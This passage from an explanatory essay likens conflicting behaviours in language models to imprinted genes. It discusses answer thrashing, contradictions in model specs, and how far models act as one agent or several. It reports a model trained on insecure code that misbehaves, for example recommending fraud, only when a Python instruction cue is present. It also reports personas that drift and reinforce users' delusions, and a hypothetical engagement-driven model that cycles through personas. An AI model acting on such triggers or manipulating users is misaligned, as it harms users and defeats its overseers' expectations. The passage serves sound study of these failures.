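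Anthropic also lists answer thrashing in its system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of online notes on that card, reports it in roughly 0.01 per cent of transcripts, about 70 per cent less often than in Opus 4.6. It adds that the model usually recovers, and that the same thing can happen with a variable name in code.

### Conflicts in the written rules

Some conflicts begin in the documents that developers write to guide training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice. They collected answers from 12 models, scored how strongly each answer favoured each value from 0 to 6, and used the spread of the scores to measure how much the models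 disagreed.

They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Three other models judged the answers by majority vote. Where the five models disagreed most, all five broke the rules or left the judges unsure in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues reason that if very different answers all fail, the rules are probably at fault. For example, if requested information could be used for either research or harm, answering may break the safety rules, while refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions".

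Hard questions might, however, produce both disagreement and mistakes even if the rules were consistent. The judges also agreed with one another only about 70 per cent of the time, so the 9.7 per cent figure is rough. The study is better evidence that the rules leave room for interpretation than of how often they contradict themselves.

Rules can contradict each other without putting parts of the model in conflict. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that annotators and training algorithms have to decide between the principles. If they always rank truth above politeness, the training signal is consistent. If their choice varies between examples, training may produce a compromise, or a model whose priorities change with details of the request.

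### What carries over from imprinting

Like the maternal and paternal copies of *Igf2*, two behaviours of a language model can have different histories and compete for one output, and the outcome depends on which is more active at the time. The GPT-4o model trained on 20 per cent insecure code had the same weights whether or not a question came with the Python instruction, but it behaved badly only when the instruction was present. Without the instruction, the capacity for bad behaviour remained in the weights, much as a silenced gene copy remains in the cell.

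Haig's theory of parental conflict does not carry over to models because it depends on differences in relatedness to siblings. A model has no siblings, and no pattern inside it is more closely related to one model than to another. Developers copy all the weights together, so a persona that dominates a model's answers leaves no more copies of itself than one that never appears. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots seems to influence the personas of later ones. But a persona that spread this way, like the goblin habit, would gain nothing at the expense of the other weights in its own network.

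Gardner and Úbeda's test of full control makes it clearer that the two patterns have opposite effects without having opposite interests. If the "say 48" feature had full control, the model would always write 48, but the feature would not benefit. If developers corrected the answer key, further training would weaken the feature, but the feature would lose nothing.

The two objectives in the first example have different best values, 1 and −1, but the developers chose those objectives, and no part of the network does better at 1 than at −1. A developer who wants a helpful model and a colleague who wants a cautious one may well have a conflict of interest, but that conflict is between two people.

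Telling contexts apart also harms the organism but helps the network. When a gene's activity comes to depend on which parent it came from, the copy that favours higher expression sets the level. A network that can distinguish code from other requests can meet both objectives, because they never apply to the same answer. Answer thrashing is the exception, since the memorised answer and the reasoning both bear on one problem.

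### One agent, several agents or a set of parts

Marks and colleagues suggest that it usually makes more sense to treat the Assistant, the character whose replies a chatbot produces, as an agent with goals than to ascribe goals to the network that generates it. They are unsure whether the character accounts for everything. On what they call the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to its characters. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask.

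The evidence is mixed. Outside the chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly continues text much like a model trained only to predict text. When asked for a poem about cats without that format, it produced the technical data of a programming file. But the Assistant's preferences sometimes appear in text that is not the Assistant's. In one test, a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin landed heads and one it dislikes if it landed tails. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before its training as an assistant, the same network gave the two outcomes about equal probability in tests of this kind.

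As with the fruit fly, it is safer to choose a description for each behaviour than for the whole system. Describing a model as one agent works well when the same priorities predict its choices across many situations, including ones that resemble unusual parts of its training. Zhang and colleagues found, for instance, that Claude models consistently put ethical responsibility first when values conflicted, while OpenAI's models favoured efficiency. This description can fail in the middle of a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes models that drifted away from the Assistant persona in long or emotional exchanges and began to reinforce users' delusions. Limiting how far the models' internal activity could move from that of the Assistant persona reduced the harm.

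A model is better described as several agents when a cue changes a whole set of its dispositions at once. Dubiński and colleagues call these "conditional personas". The term is useful if it helps predict new behaviour. For example, someone who sees a model recommend fraud after the Python instruction could expect it to lie or threaten after that instruction too. Unlike maternal and paternal genes, these personas are normally active one at a time, so there is no reason to think they bargain over each answer.

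Describing the parts works best when no set of aims predicts the behaviour, as with the memorised 48 or the habit of answering "No". It is also needed when the aim does not belong to any persona. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers train to keep users engaged. It might learn to switch personas whenever a user seems bored, until one holds their attention. None of the personas would need to care about engagement, so studying only their goals would not explain why the model kept switching.
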